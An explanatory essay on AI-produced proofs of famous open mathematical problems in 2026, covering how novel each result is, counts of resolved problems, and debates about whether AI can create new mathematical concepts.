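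The word "density" in the original statement of problem 125 was ambiguous. The Lean version used natural density, which exists only if the share of whole numbers in the set approaches a limit. After the system proved that version, the team changed the statement to lower density, which always exists, and the system solved that too. Liu notes that OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations led to a public dispute over whether its Lean statement matches the claim in words.

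Before attempting its 492 conjectures about integer sequences, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that each sequence, as defined in Lean, begins with the right numbers. This safeguard catches errors in how a sequence is defined, but not in how the conjecture about it is translated, so people also reviewed the 44 successful proofs.

Lean can't check whether a theorem matters either, and Jiang and colleagues leave that question to experts. The program that chose AlphaProof's exercises ranked them by "interestingness", counting a problem as interesting if AlphaProof had barely tried it or solved it only some of the time. That is a sensible way to choose exercises, but it doesn't measure what mathematicians find interesting. Hubert and colleagues describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste as an open research question.

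Computers can already produce both a conjecture and its proof. In 1996 Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, proposed a limit on how many endpoints a tree can have if it connects all the points of a network, and AlphaProof Nexus has since proved it. People who work on networks are the ones to judge whether the limit is worth knowing.

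## The results of 2026 examined for novelty

Obscure problems may have forgotten solutions, as many of the Erdős problems did, but famous ones are unlikely to have them. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems. The five below are listed in the order they were settled. They differ considerably in how much the model contributed and how much it relied on earlier work and human guidance.

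### Unit distances

If you place n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In 1946 Erdős got a good answer from a square grid, using numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways. For example, 1,105 equals 33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12² and 24² + 23². By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of 33 squares across and 4 up has length √1105 squares, and so does every step you get by swapping the two numbers or reversing a direction. The four sums give 32 such steps. If the grid lines are 1/√1105 apart, every point far enough from the edge has 32 others at distance exactly 1.

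Multiplying 1,105 by 29 doubles the number of steps to 64, but the steps get longer, so the grid needs about 29 times as many points. The next primes that work are 37 and 41, so each doubling multiplies the number of points by more than the last. The number of unit distances grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better. The problem stayed open for eighty years, and *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) notes that mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true.

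In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it. Liu describes a construction that uses an argument by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich and number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the fractions. Factoring in one of the simplest number fields, built from √−1, produces the 32 steps. Larger fields offer more ways to factor, but their numbers are usually also spread more thinly, which cancels the gain. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich proved that some number fields start an infinite tower of ever larger fields in which the thinning stays bounded.

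In such a tower, a field of size d can give roughly n = A^d points, each with roughly B^d neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are fixed numbers above 1. Since B^d is a fixed power of A^d, the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, which the conjecture ruled out. The points start in a space of many dimensions, but a suitable projection onto the plane keeps the unit steps at length 1.

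Erdős's grid and the 1964 theorem had both been published decades earlier, in fields whose specialists seldom need each other's papers. The model's contribution was to connect them, as Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, though working out the consequences was far harder here. Nine mathematicians then verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for a journal such as the *Annals*.

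Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This suggests that such models had become able to find the connection, and that the first disproof was not just a lucky run. But if Anthropic's attempt came after the news, knowing that the conjecture was false would have helped a great deal.

The disproof had not been published before and, as far as anyone has found, no mathematician already knew it. It was not routine, since attempts on the problem had failed for eighty years. It introduced no new concept, because number theorists already knew every object in it.

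### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves points using only addition and multiplication. The map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is easy to undo by subtracting y² from the first coordinate. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere always has a polynomial map that undoes it.

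The condition prevents the map from folding or squashing space near any one point, but the map might still send two distant points to the same place. It is easy to find non-polynomial maps that do this. The map that sends (x, y) to (e^x, y·e^(−x)) has determinant 1 everywhere, yet over the complex numbers it sends (x, y) and (x + 2πi, y) to the same point. Most mathematicians believed that polynomial maps could not do this.

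In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It is a polynomial map of degree 7 in three complex variables that has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant but sends some different points to the same point. It also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case is still open, and according to Liu it is the one experts mostly care about.

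Checking the map requires calculating the determinant and comparing the map's values at two points. Researchers verified it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day, and Tao wrote an explanation. Finding the map was much harder. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 360. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 possible maps. The determinant of such a map has up to 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero.

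Nobody could search that space blindly. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) suggests that the AI combined intuition acquired in training with extensive computation. That fits the arithmetic, but it is a guess, and the finished map doesn't show how much Alpöge narrowed the search and how much Claude did.

Nobody had known of such a map, so it was new to the record and to mathematicians, and finding one after 87 years was clearly not routine. But the map is an ordinary object, three polynomials that a student could have written down, so it adds no new concept by itself.

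### The group that finite sets cannot imitate

A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done in sequence, such as the rotations of a cube or the whole numbers under addition. Some infinite groups have good finite imitations. For example, a clock with a million positions imitates the whole numbers if each number turns the hand that many places. Turning by 3 and then by 5 has the same effect as turning by 8, and different numbers below a thousand move the hand to different positions.

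A group is *sofic* if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate any finite part of it as closely as desired. The rearrangements must combine as the members of that part do, and those representing different members must differ, at all but a small fraction of positions. Many groups have been proved sofic, and until August 2026 nobody had found a group that was not.

On 1 August OpenAI released solutions by its model Astra to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. One solution gave the first example of a non-sofic group. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) judged from talks he had attended that whether such groups exist was among the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

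The group is a witness, like the Jacobian map, but checking it is very different. No calculation can show that a group is non-sofic, because that requires a proof that no rearrangements of any finite set, however large, approximate the group closely enough. Most of the work is therefore in proving a general theorem about the group, and Lean checked that theorem.

The parts that already existed are harder to list. Gowers says that mathematicians had already published several proposals for building such a group, so the model did not have to invent a strategy from scratch. Liu adds that researchers in the field suggested that key ideas in the August results may have come from their unpublished work.

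This complaint is about where the ideas came from, so a Lean proof cannot resolve it. Specialists could compare dated drafts with the proof, but only OpenAI can check whether its model had seen them. As with Alon's proof, even a close match would not show that the model had used the drafts, because the published proposals could have led two groups to the same approach.

Even if the researchers are right, the theorem was new to the published record when OpenAI released it. But in that case the ideas behind it would not have been new to mathematicians, and some may not have been new to the model. Of the five results, this one's novelty depends most on evidence that outsiders don't have.

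### What Gowers thought in August

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, published his essay on 12 August and expected it to date quickly. He noticed that the most famous results so far were almost all counterexamples. He named the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, the non-sofic group, and another of the ten August results, on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number here is how many points a network needs before every colouring of its lines with k colours contains a single-coloured triangle. Astra had proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in k.

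In considering whether models were particularly good at counterexamples, Gowers first tried to define the term and found that a statement's logical form doesn't determine whether it counts as one. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Written formally, this begins with "there is a number N such that ...", but people consider it a theorem rather than an example. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that, in every dimension, there are two ways of measuring length that differ from each other about as much as possible. This statement has nearly the same logical form as Vinogradov's, but people consider it an example because the difficulty lay in finding the two ways of measuring length.

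Gowers reserves the word "counterexample" for an object that refutes something people had good reason to believe. Few if any experts were convinced that all groups are sofic, so he would call Astra's group a first example, although OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample. He was also neutral about the Ramsey question, and his attempts on it long ago had gone in what proved to be the right direction.

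Gowers concluded that models' success at finding examples was probably a side effect of a more general strength. Because they know an enormous amount of mathematics and work fast enough to fail many times, they should do well wherever the best method is to try many ideas, none of them especially original, until one works. Some ways of finding an example suit this approach, such as running through standard cases or choosing an object at random. Others need a sense of whether one is making progress, as when a mathematician leaves most of an object unspecified and fills in the details as they become necessary for the proof. Gowers called this sense a "nose" and doubted that models had learned it, since published proofs leave out the dead ends.

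Part of his evidence came from his own discussions of open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro. Instead of an answer, its response was often a claim that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, and after five such reductions there was no obvious progress. The drafts in which AlphaProof Nexus moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma fit this pattern well.

He also reported that experts were commonly amazed at first, then thought that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable person could have found it with the right small hint. This reaction is weaker evidence against novelty than it sounds, because the missing hint looks small once someone has seen the proof. In the unit distance problem, the hint would have been the discovery itself.

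Gowers admitted that he had no scientific answer. When a model produces what looks like a deep idea, it may have adapted a similar argument from the literature, and it is hard to tell whether it has. He proposed testing weaker models, partly shielded from the literature, on a carefully designed set of problems. He would be convinced by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, the work that led to Ellenberg and Gijswijt's upper bound of 2.756. The proof should use a method that is hard to find by chance but seems natural afterwards. He thought models would probably do this quite soon.

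### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model that the company had tried on about 4,000. The manuscripts cover about 9% of the problems attempted, and this is one of the few cases in which a company published both the number of problems attempted and the number with results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. On those figures the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

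Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The rest have to be checked by human readers, who had only just received them. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen within a day. Liu attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. At least seventeen manuscripts needed correction, but there could be more, because nobody could have read hundreds of papers in a day.

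Some of the results also depend on others. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a question left over from the tenth problem on David Hilbert's list of 1900. The 62-page proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent, given a single prompt, had produced almost all of the results. People therefore contributed the questions, the literature and the checking, but gave the model little guidance. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so nobody outside the company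 can trace how the model reached the others.

The origin of the ideas is sometimes visible anyway. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the days after the release. Roman Sauer has a favourite technique that replaces a curved space with a related object from the theory of dynamical systems. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. Sauer found the technique and both papers in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions deeply creative.

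The release also contained a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a strip, where the real part is 1/2. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from slivers at the strip's edges. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip's width contains no zeros. Lean has checked the proof.

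Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who had never imagined that anyone would get such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So a proof that specialists thought was out of reach could still, by its own description, mostly combine known methods.

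### Local smoothing

Twelve days after the release, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus. A round wave closing in on its centre grows taller as it shrinks. In three dimensions, a wave of height 1 at distance 1 from the centre reaches height 100 when it is 1/100 away, but it stays that high for only about a hundredth of the time. Averaged over time, the wave is therefore much less extreme than at its peak. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured exactly how much less, for waves of every shape.

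Local smoothing mattered because mathematicians had already proved that it would imply two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a line segment in every direction must have the same dimension as the space around it, even though its volume can be zero. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and one of the October manuscripts dealt with four dimensions. The new theorem covered all dimensions.

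OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) accompanied the result. The models found the proof on 18 October, a Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October.

People had supplied the conjecture and the chain of implications that made it valuable. The decisive idea is harder to identify, because a Lean file does not mark which of its steps are new, and by early December specialists had had the proof for less than six weeks. The theorem had certainly not been published before. It was very probably new to mathematicians too, since few experts in the field could have missed a proof that settled three of its main conjectures. Strong analysts had worked on the problem for thirty-five years and obtained only partial results, which shows that the usual methods, used in the usual way, were not enough. It is still undecided whether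 the proof contains a new concept.

This result also weakens the observation that Gowers started from. Local smoothing is a statement about all waves, so no single object could have settled it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude's November proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet's L-functions, a family of related functions that govern how primes are distributed among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

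*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps, of which the first is by far the hardest. It concerns sums over the primes and their powers. In the sum for a given limit y, each prime power n up to y contributes the logarithm of its prime multiplied by (y/n − 1). For y = 1,000,000, a simple formula predicts a total of about 12.24 million, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the real total must be within about 46 of the predicted value.

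1. The proof shows that certain combinations of such sums never exceed their predicted values by much more than the square root of y, throughout long stretches of y that start as late as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the centre line would push the sums above that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there is none.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left, and all of them lie on the line.

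*Where the first step comes from.* In the 1940s André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary approach. It uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, where a repeated zero counts as many times as it repeats (its multiplicity). If one can build such a polynomial so that every solution of the equation is a zero repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions. The whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity.

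Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established construction that turns a highly symmetric function into one with a different kind of symmetry. The number of lifts in the chain grows like the square root of the range of primes, so primes up to a trillion require about a million lifts.

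Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with this decisive idea. Alpöge had started with two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the search towards a comparable setting for the primes. He has said that Claude then far outpaced him and suggested the length of the chain. His timeline runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November. He has acknowledged that he recognised Stepanov's method, without the multiplicity, in one of OpenAI's arguments about the zeta function, so OpenAI's published proof helped him direct Claude.

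The rest of the material was older. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Maier mentions Iwasawa theory and relative trace formulas among its ingredients, both large subjects with their own literature.

The proof archive contained 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

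*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents a further check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed six checkers the next day.

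The theorem was clearly new to the record and to mathematicians, and it was not routine. The fifth sense of "new" is hard to apply because people still cannot follow the whole proof. Its chain of a million theta lifts might be a new tool that number theorists can use elsewhere, or only a very long application of an old one.

The proof does bear on Gowers's idea of a nose. Alpöge evidently supplied some of that nose by choosing the direction and recognising which analogies were promising. But a model that only tried many unoriginal ideas would be unlikely to propose imitating multiplicity with a chain of that length. This is a single case, and the main evidence for the division of labour is the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that built Claude.

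### Counting the results

Five results picked because they are famous cannot show what AI systems usually do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) attempts a count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

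Other counts choose the problems differently. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by repeatedly asking language models which of two is more important and combining the answers. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems.

| Count | How it ranks or chooses problems | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| djbinder | mentions in papers | 32 of the top 100 resolved in six months |
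| Leech and colleagues, using the ProofAtlas ranking | language models' judgments of importance | 90 of the top 500 among the apparent proofs in OpenAI's October release |
| Pagel | Wikipedia's list | 13 solutions in 2026, all with AI, against about 3 a year from 2015 to 2025 |

All three show a sudden jump, so the jump doesn't depend on one way of choosing problems. The exact figures do depend on how the problems are chosen. For example, Pagel's thirteen include a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is a physics proposal, not a theorem.

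Counting mentions doesn't require anyone to judge importance, and a problem can't enter the list just because an AI system solved it. But mentions measure how much people talk about a problem, which depends only partly on its depth. Papers mention the Riemann hypothesis often partly because thousands of results assume it. Problems in fields with many authors will tend to outrank those in small fields, and a question without a settled name is hard to count.

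Related problems can also inflate the count. The proof of local smoothing also settled the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, so if all three are on the list, one achievement counts as three. The same can happen with the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisations. This happens with human results too, but a list of famous problems linked by known implications can shrink very quickly once the strongest of them is settled. The count also leaves out failures, so it gives the share of famous problems that have been settled, which is not the chance that a model will solve the next one.

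djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, and found no support for it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The October release points the same way, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%, though some of those results may appear in both counts.

The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI is worse than people at finding counterexamples. If there were 60 AI results, it would be the difference between 12 and 15 counterexamples, which could easily be due to chance. The figures do show that counterexamples are a minority, but they depend on what counts as a counterexample. Two careful people could classify Gowers's non-sofic group differently, for example.

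Gowers and djbinder were looking at different periods. By mid-August the most celebrated results were objects that someone could exhibit, but the great general theorems came in October and November. The pattern Gowers noticed therefore no longer held by the time of the later count. That count is weaker evidence against his explanation, that models succeed by knowing a great deal and trying a great many things, because that method can produce proofs as well as examples.

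A stricter test would compare success rates on true and false conjectures. If only a tenth of the conjectures that OpenAI's model attempted were false, but a fifth of its successes were counterexamples, then it did markedly better on false conjectures than on true ones. Nobody can calculate these rates, because nobody knows which of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve involve false conjectures.

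## New results and new concepts

None of the five famous results clearly added a new kind of mathematical object. Some people think this is because machines can find new results but can't form the ideas that new theories start from. Two writers made careful versions of this claim in 2026, one about physics and one about mathematics.

### Einstein's starting point

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who worked on AlphaProof, uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning. The rule that rain makes the street wet can illustrate it.

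- *Deduction* starts from the rule and the fact that it rained, and concludes that the street is wet.
- *Induction* starts from many rainy days and wet streets, and arrives at the rule.
- *Abduction* starts from a wet street and proposes that it rained. If no known rule explains the wet street, it proposes a new one.

Of deduction, induction and abduction, only deduction guarantees its conclusion when its premises are true. Abduction infers an explanation from an observation, such as rain from a wet street, and it can be wrong because a burst pipe also wets a street. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models have mastered induction, because training compresses the patterns in a huge body of text, and are quickly mastering deduction. He calls them "structurally incapable" of the abduction that a new theory needs.

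His evidence is how Einstein reached general relativity, the theory that replaced Newton's account of gravity. When Einstein began in 1907, the one known anomaly in Newton's theory was that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than predicted, or about one extra turn every three million years. Astronomers had proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, caused the discrepancy. A system that changed its theory only to reduce its prediction errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce, and adding a planet was a much smaller change than adopting a new theory of space and time.

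Einstein imagined a person falling off a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are equivalent. He could not have deduced this from any existing theory, so he took it as a premise.

The rest took him until November 1915. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly do this part of the work, including finding the mistaken assumption, but he thinks it could not supply the premise. He suggests world models as a remedy. These simulate an environment that a program can act in, so a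 model could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and observe what happens.

This history is a good argument that general relativity did not come from fitting data. It tells us less about language models, because Zahavy assumes they only do induction and deduction. Yet he says that the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark, which show two to five examples of a hidden rule, require an abductive leap, and language models have solved many of them. He adds that those puzzles leave out the physical simulation behind Einstein's idea. The ability he thinks is missing is therefore narrower than abduction in general. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences. About mathematics he says only that the simulation would have to explore "the abstract landscape of formal systems", and a model that computes examples in code already does some of that.

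In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict for a different reason. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. By July 2026 they could name AI discoveries in the first two groups but none in the third. They think a large enough search turns up plenty of unusual ideas, but that models lack a sense of which ones are worth pursuing. Top physicists seldom write that judgement down, so models have little to learn it from, which is close to what Gowers said about a mathematician's "nose". If Shalyt and colleagues are right, a better way of scoring ideas could close much of the gap, but it wouldn't if Zahavy is right, because the idea that matters would never be among those scored.

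### Models that know only the past

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said that success would amount to artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can rediscover known breakthroughs more generally.

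The early cutoff is meant to prevent contamination. A present-day model has been trained on the history of physics, and disguising the question doesn't help much. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a small open OpenAI model on three historical episodes and two invented ones, asking it to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the researchers kept the real names, but only 48% when they renamed every quantity, where guessing would give 50%. Relativity was the exception. The model still scored perfectly on it after the renaming, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

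Several people have trained language models only on old texts. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), drawing on a feature in *Nature*, describes some results in *Science and Technology Daily*. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it experiments that physicists could already do. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and most of its other answers failed. Hla also gave it the thought experiment with the lift. Zahavy thinks models can't come up with such a thought experiment themselves, so even a success there would not have answered his objection.

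Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They have reported no discoveries by it, but they showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it for new ones. Given a function that shifts every letter forward five places, it wrote the function that undoes the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a tiny step, but the model's training text contained nothing about programming digital computers.

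Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult because an old book may have a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. Talkie, for example, had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. If a model contains information about an event from after its cutoff, its training data must include later text.

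The failures so far are weak evidence about what language models can do in principle. Hla's *GPT-1905*, a sister model with a slightly later cutoff, was trained on about 40 billion tokens, while a large modern model is trained on trillions. Old books also have to be scanned and transcribed, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. They estimate that enough text survives from before 1931 to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems that settled open problems in 2026, and a 1911 cutoff leaves less text. Training by reward is also difficult, because the exercises and their marking must not reveal what people learned later. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model as the judge and admit that this influenced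 talkie's behaviour.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest another way to avoid contamination, by inventing a world with its own hidden laws and asking an AI system to find them. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues did something similar with simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law. Zhang reports that their model, built for orbital mechanics, arrived at a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. So learning to predict orbits does not by itself produce the law behind them. The experiment is weaker evidence about a system that can write down a candidate law, test it on every planetary system and throw it away if it fails.

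### Where mathematical concepts come from

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) starts from Zahavy's remark about mathematics. Silvère Gangloff, a researcher at the University of Ostrava, doubts that mathematics has a single jump. He describes four ways in which new concepts have arisen, and for each he separates what current systems might do from what he thinks they can't.

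| Source of the concept | Example | Within reach of current systems | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practice that mathematicians turn into an object of study | Turing's machine | judging a proposed definition by what follows from it | choosing which practice to define |
| An idea borrowed from science | entropy, taken from physics into the theory of random processes | nothing yet | possibly all of it, until world models improve |
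| A problem that needs solving | Galois's groups | finding an example or counterexample | a theory that reorganises the subject |
| A link between distant fields | a connection between two descriptions of knots | spotting a match between quantities people can already compute | building the link when none exists |

Turing based his machine on how a person calculates by rule. A clerk looks at one symbol at a time, and what they write and do next depends only on that symbol and the stage of the work. Turing turned this into a precise definition. For example, a machine that adds 1 to a binary number starts at the last digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one place left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. So 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). The definition let Turing prove his 1936 result about what mechanical procedures cannot decide.

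Galois's groups came from the question of which equations can be solved using roots. Niels Henrik Abel had shown by 1824 that no general formula built from roots solves every equation of degree five, though some of these equations can be solved that way. Galois looked at the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions. The equation x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3, which can be put in 24 orders. Swapping √2 with √3 makes some true statements false, such as the statement that the first solution's square is 2. Only four rearrangements keep every statement of this sort true: leaving everything in place, swapping √2 with −√2, swapping √3 with −√3, and doing both swaps.

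Those four make up the equation's group. Galois showed that a formula using roots exists exactly when the group can be broken down in stages, with the order of operations making no difference within each stage. The group of x⁵ − 2, which has 20 members, can be broken down this way, but the group of x⁵ − x − 1, which contains all 120 rearrangements of its five solutions, cannot. The groups explain why only the first equation has such a formula, which a list of solved equations could not have done.

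Gangloff's premise is that current systems search among objects of a type that somebody has already fixed. FunSearch looks for priority functions, and AlphaEvolve looks for whatever construction its prompt names. Turing had no list of possible definitions of calculation to score, because he first had to see calculation as something one could define. Gangloff concludes that more computing power will not help, since the systems would only search the same type more thoroughly. He calls this "a completeness claim, not an efficiency one", meaning that there is some mathematics these systems could never produce. He acknowledges that the premise is a guess from the pattern of results and calls it a bet that he could lose.

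### Is the type fixed by the system or by the task?

Most of the evidence for this premise reflects the tasks people gave the systems. FunSearch's developers wrote the program skeleton and left one function blank. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 questions that other people had posed. AlphaProof was rewarded only for settling the statement it was given, so a good definition earned nothing unless it led to a proof. A person who was only ever asked for objects of a named type would have the same record.

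Galois and Turing also began with other people's questions. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that decides whether a logical statement is valid. Proving that no such procedure exists requires a definition of "procedure". Alonzo Church and Emil Post published definitions equivalent to Turing's in the same year. Turing's own idea was to use a clerk at work as the model, which helped persuade people that his definition was the right one. But the hard step, according to Gangloff, is noticing that there is something to define, and Hilbert and Ackermann's question had already made that largely apparent.

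A general language model is not obviously limited to a fixed type of object, because it writes text, and every definition that a mathematician could publish is text. Lean also lets its users define new kinds of object in the middle of a development. The model's candidate space therefore contains Galois's groups, but only in the way that Borges's library, which holds every possible book, contains Galois's papers. This refutes the claim that such a system could never produce a new type of object, however long it ran. It remains open whether a model is at all likely to write a good new definition, and whether anything in the system would pick it out from thousands of useless ones. These questions are about efficiency, and Gangloff said he was not making claims of that kind.

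Gangloff also grants that every new definition is built from older ones, and his examples bear this out. Joseph-Louis Lagrange was studying rearrangements of solutions decades before Galois. Another of his examples is the curve that Gerhard Frey used in the 1980s to connect Fermat's Last Theorem with a different part of number theory. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ had a solution that the theorem rules out, the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ) would have properties so strange that, as others later proved, it cannot exist. Gangloff argues that there were no candidates to search until Frey built this one. But it is an elliptic curve, a type of object mathematicians had long studied. Frey's originality was in choosing this particular curve and seeing how it could be used.

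If that counts as creating something beyond the reach of current systems, then the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, which Alpöge credits to Claude, is a good candidate for a counterexample. As with Frey's curve, the parts were familiar, and the chain was built because a long-wanted theorem would follow from it. Gangloff wrote three months before the proof appeared.

### A framework on request

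In August 2026, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and a co-author wrote on Schneier on Security that AI's mathematical results were either counterexamples or applications of known techniques to problems where experts had not known of them or had not thought to use them. They thought a specialist in algebraic number theory who set out to refute the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but no such specialist had a reason to try. They had not yet seen an AI system develop a substantial new conceptual framework, but they expected to, and guessed that it would happen "sooner rather than later". Mullainathan, quoted by Zhang, gives the model more credit, calling the unit distance disproof a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions, though it drew on ideas already in the literature.

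Two large results since then fit the first group well enough, at least by their logical form, because both are results that something exists. On 23 August Alpöge posted a 108-page construction, produced by Claude under his direction, that gives the six-dimensional sphere a complex structure, which roughly means that one can do calculus with complex numbers consistently all over it. Heinz Hopf asked in 1947 whether that was possible. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid with friction and no outside force can break down in finite time.

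A much smaller result comes closer to a framework. Liu describes how the mathematicians A. Shelley and H. Bosch used Pharos, the system of cooperating agents that replaced Danus, on two problems. One is about networks of shortest paths whose pulls balance at every junction, and the other is about point particles that collide according to Newton's laws. Shelley had lower bounds for both. For the networks, Bosch had an upper bound that grew faster than any exponential.

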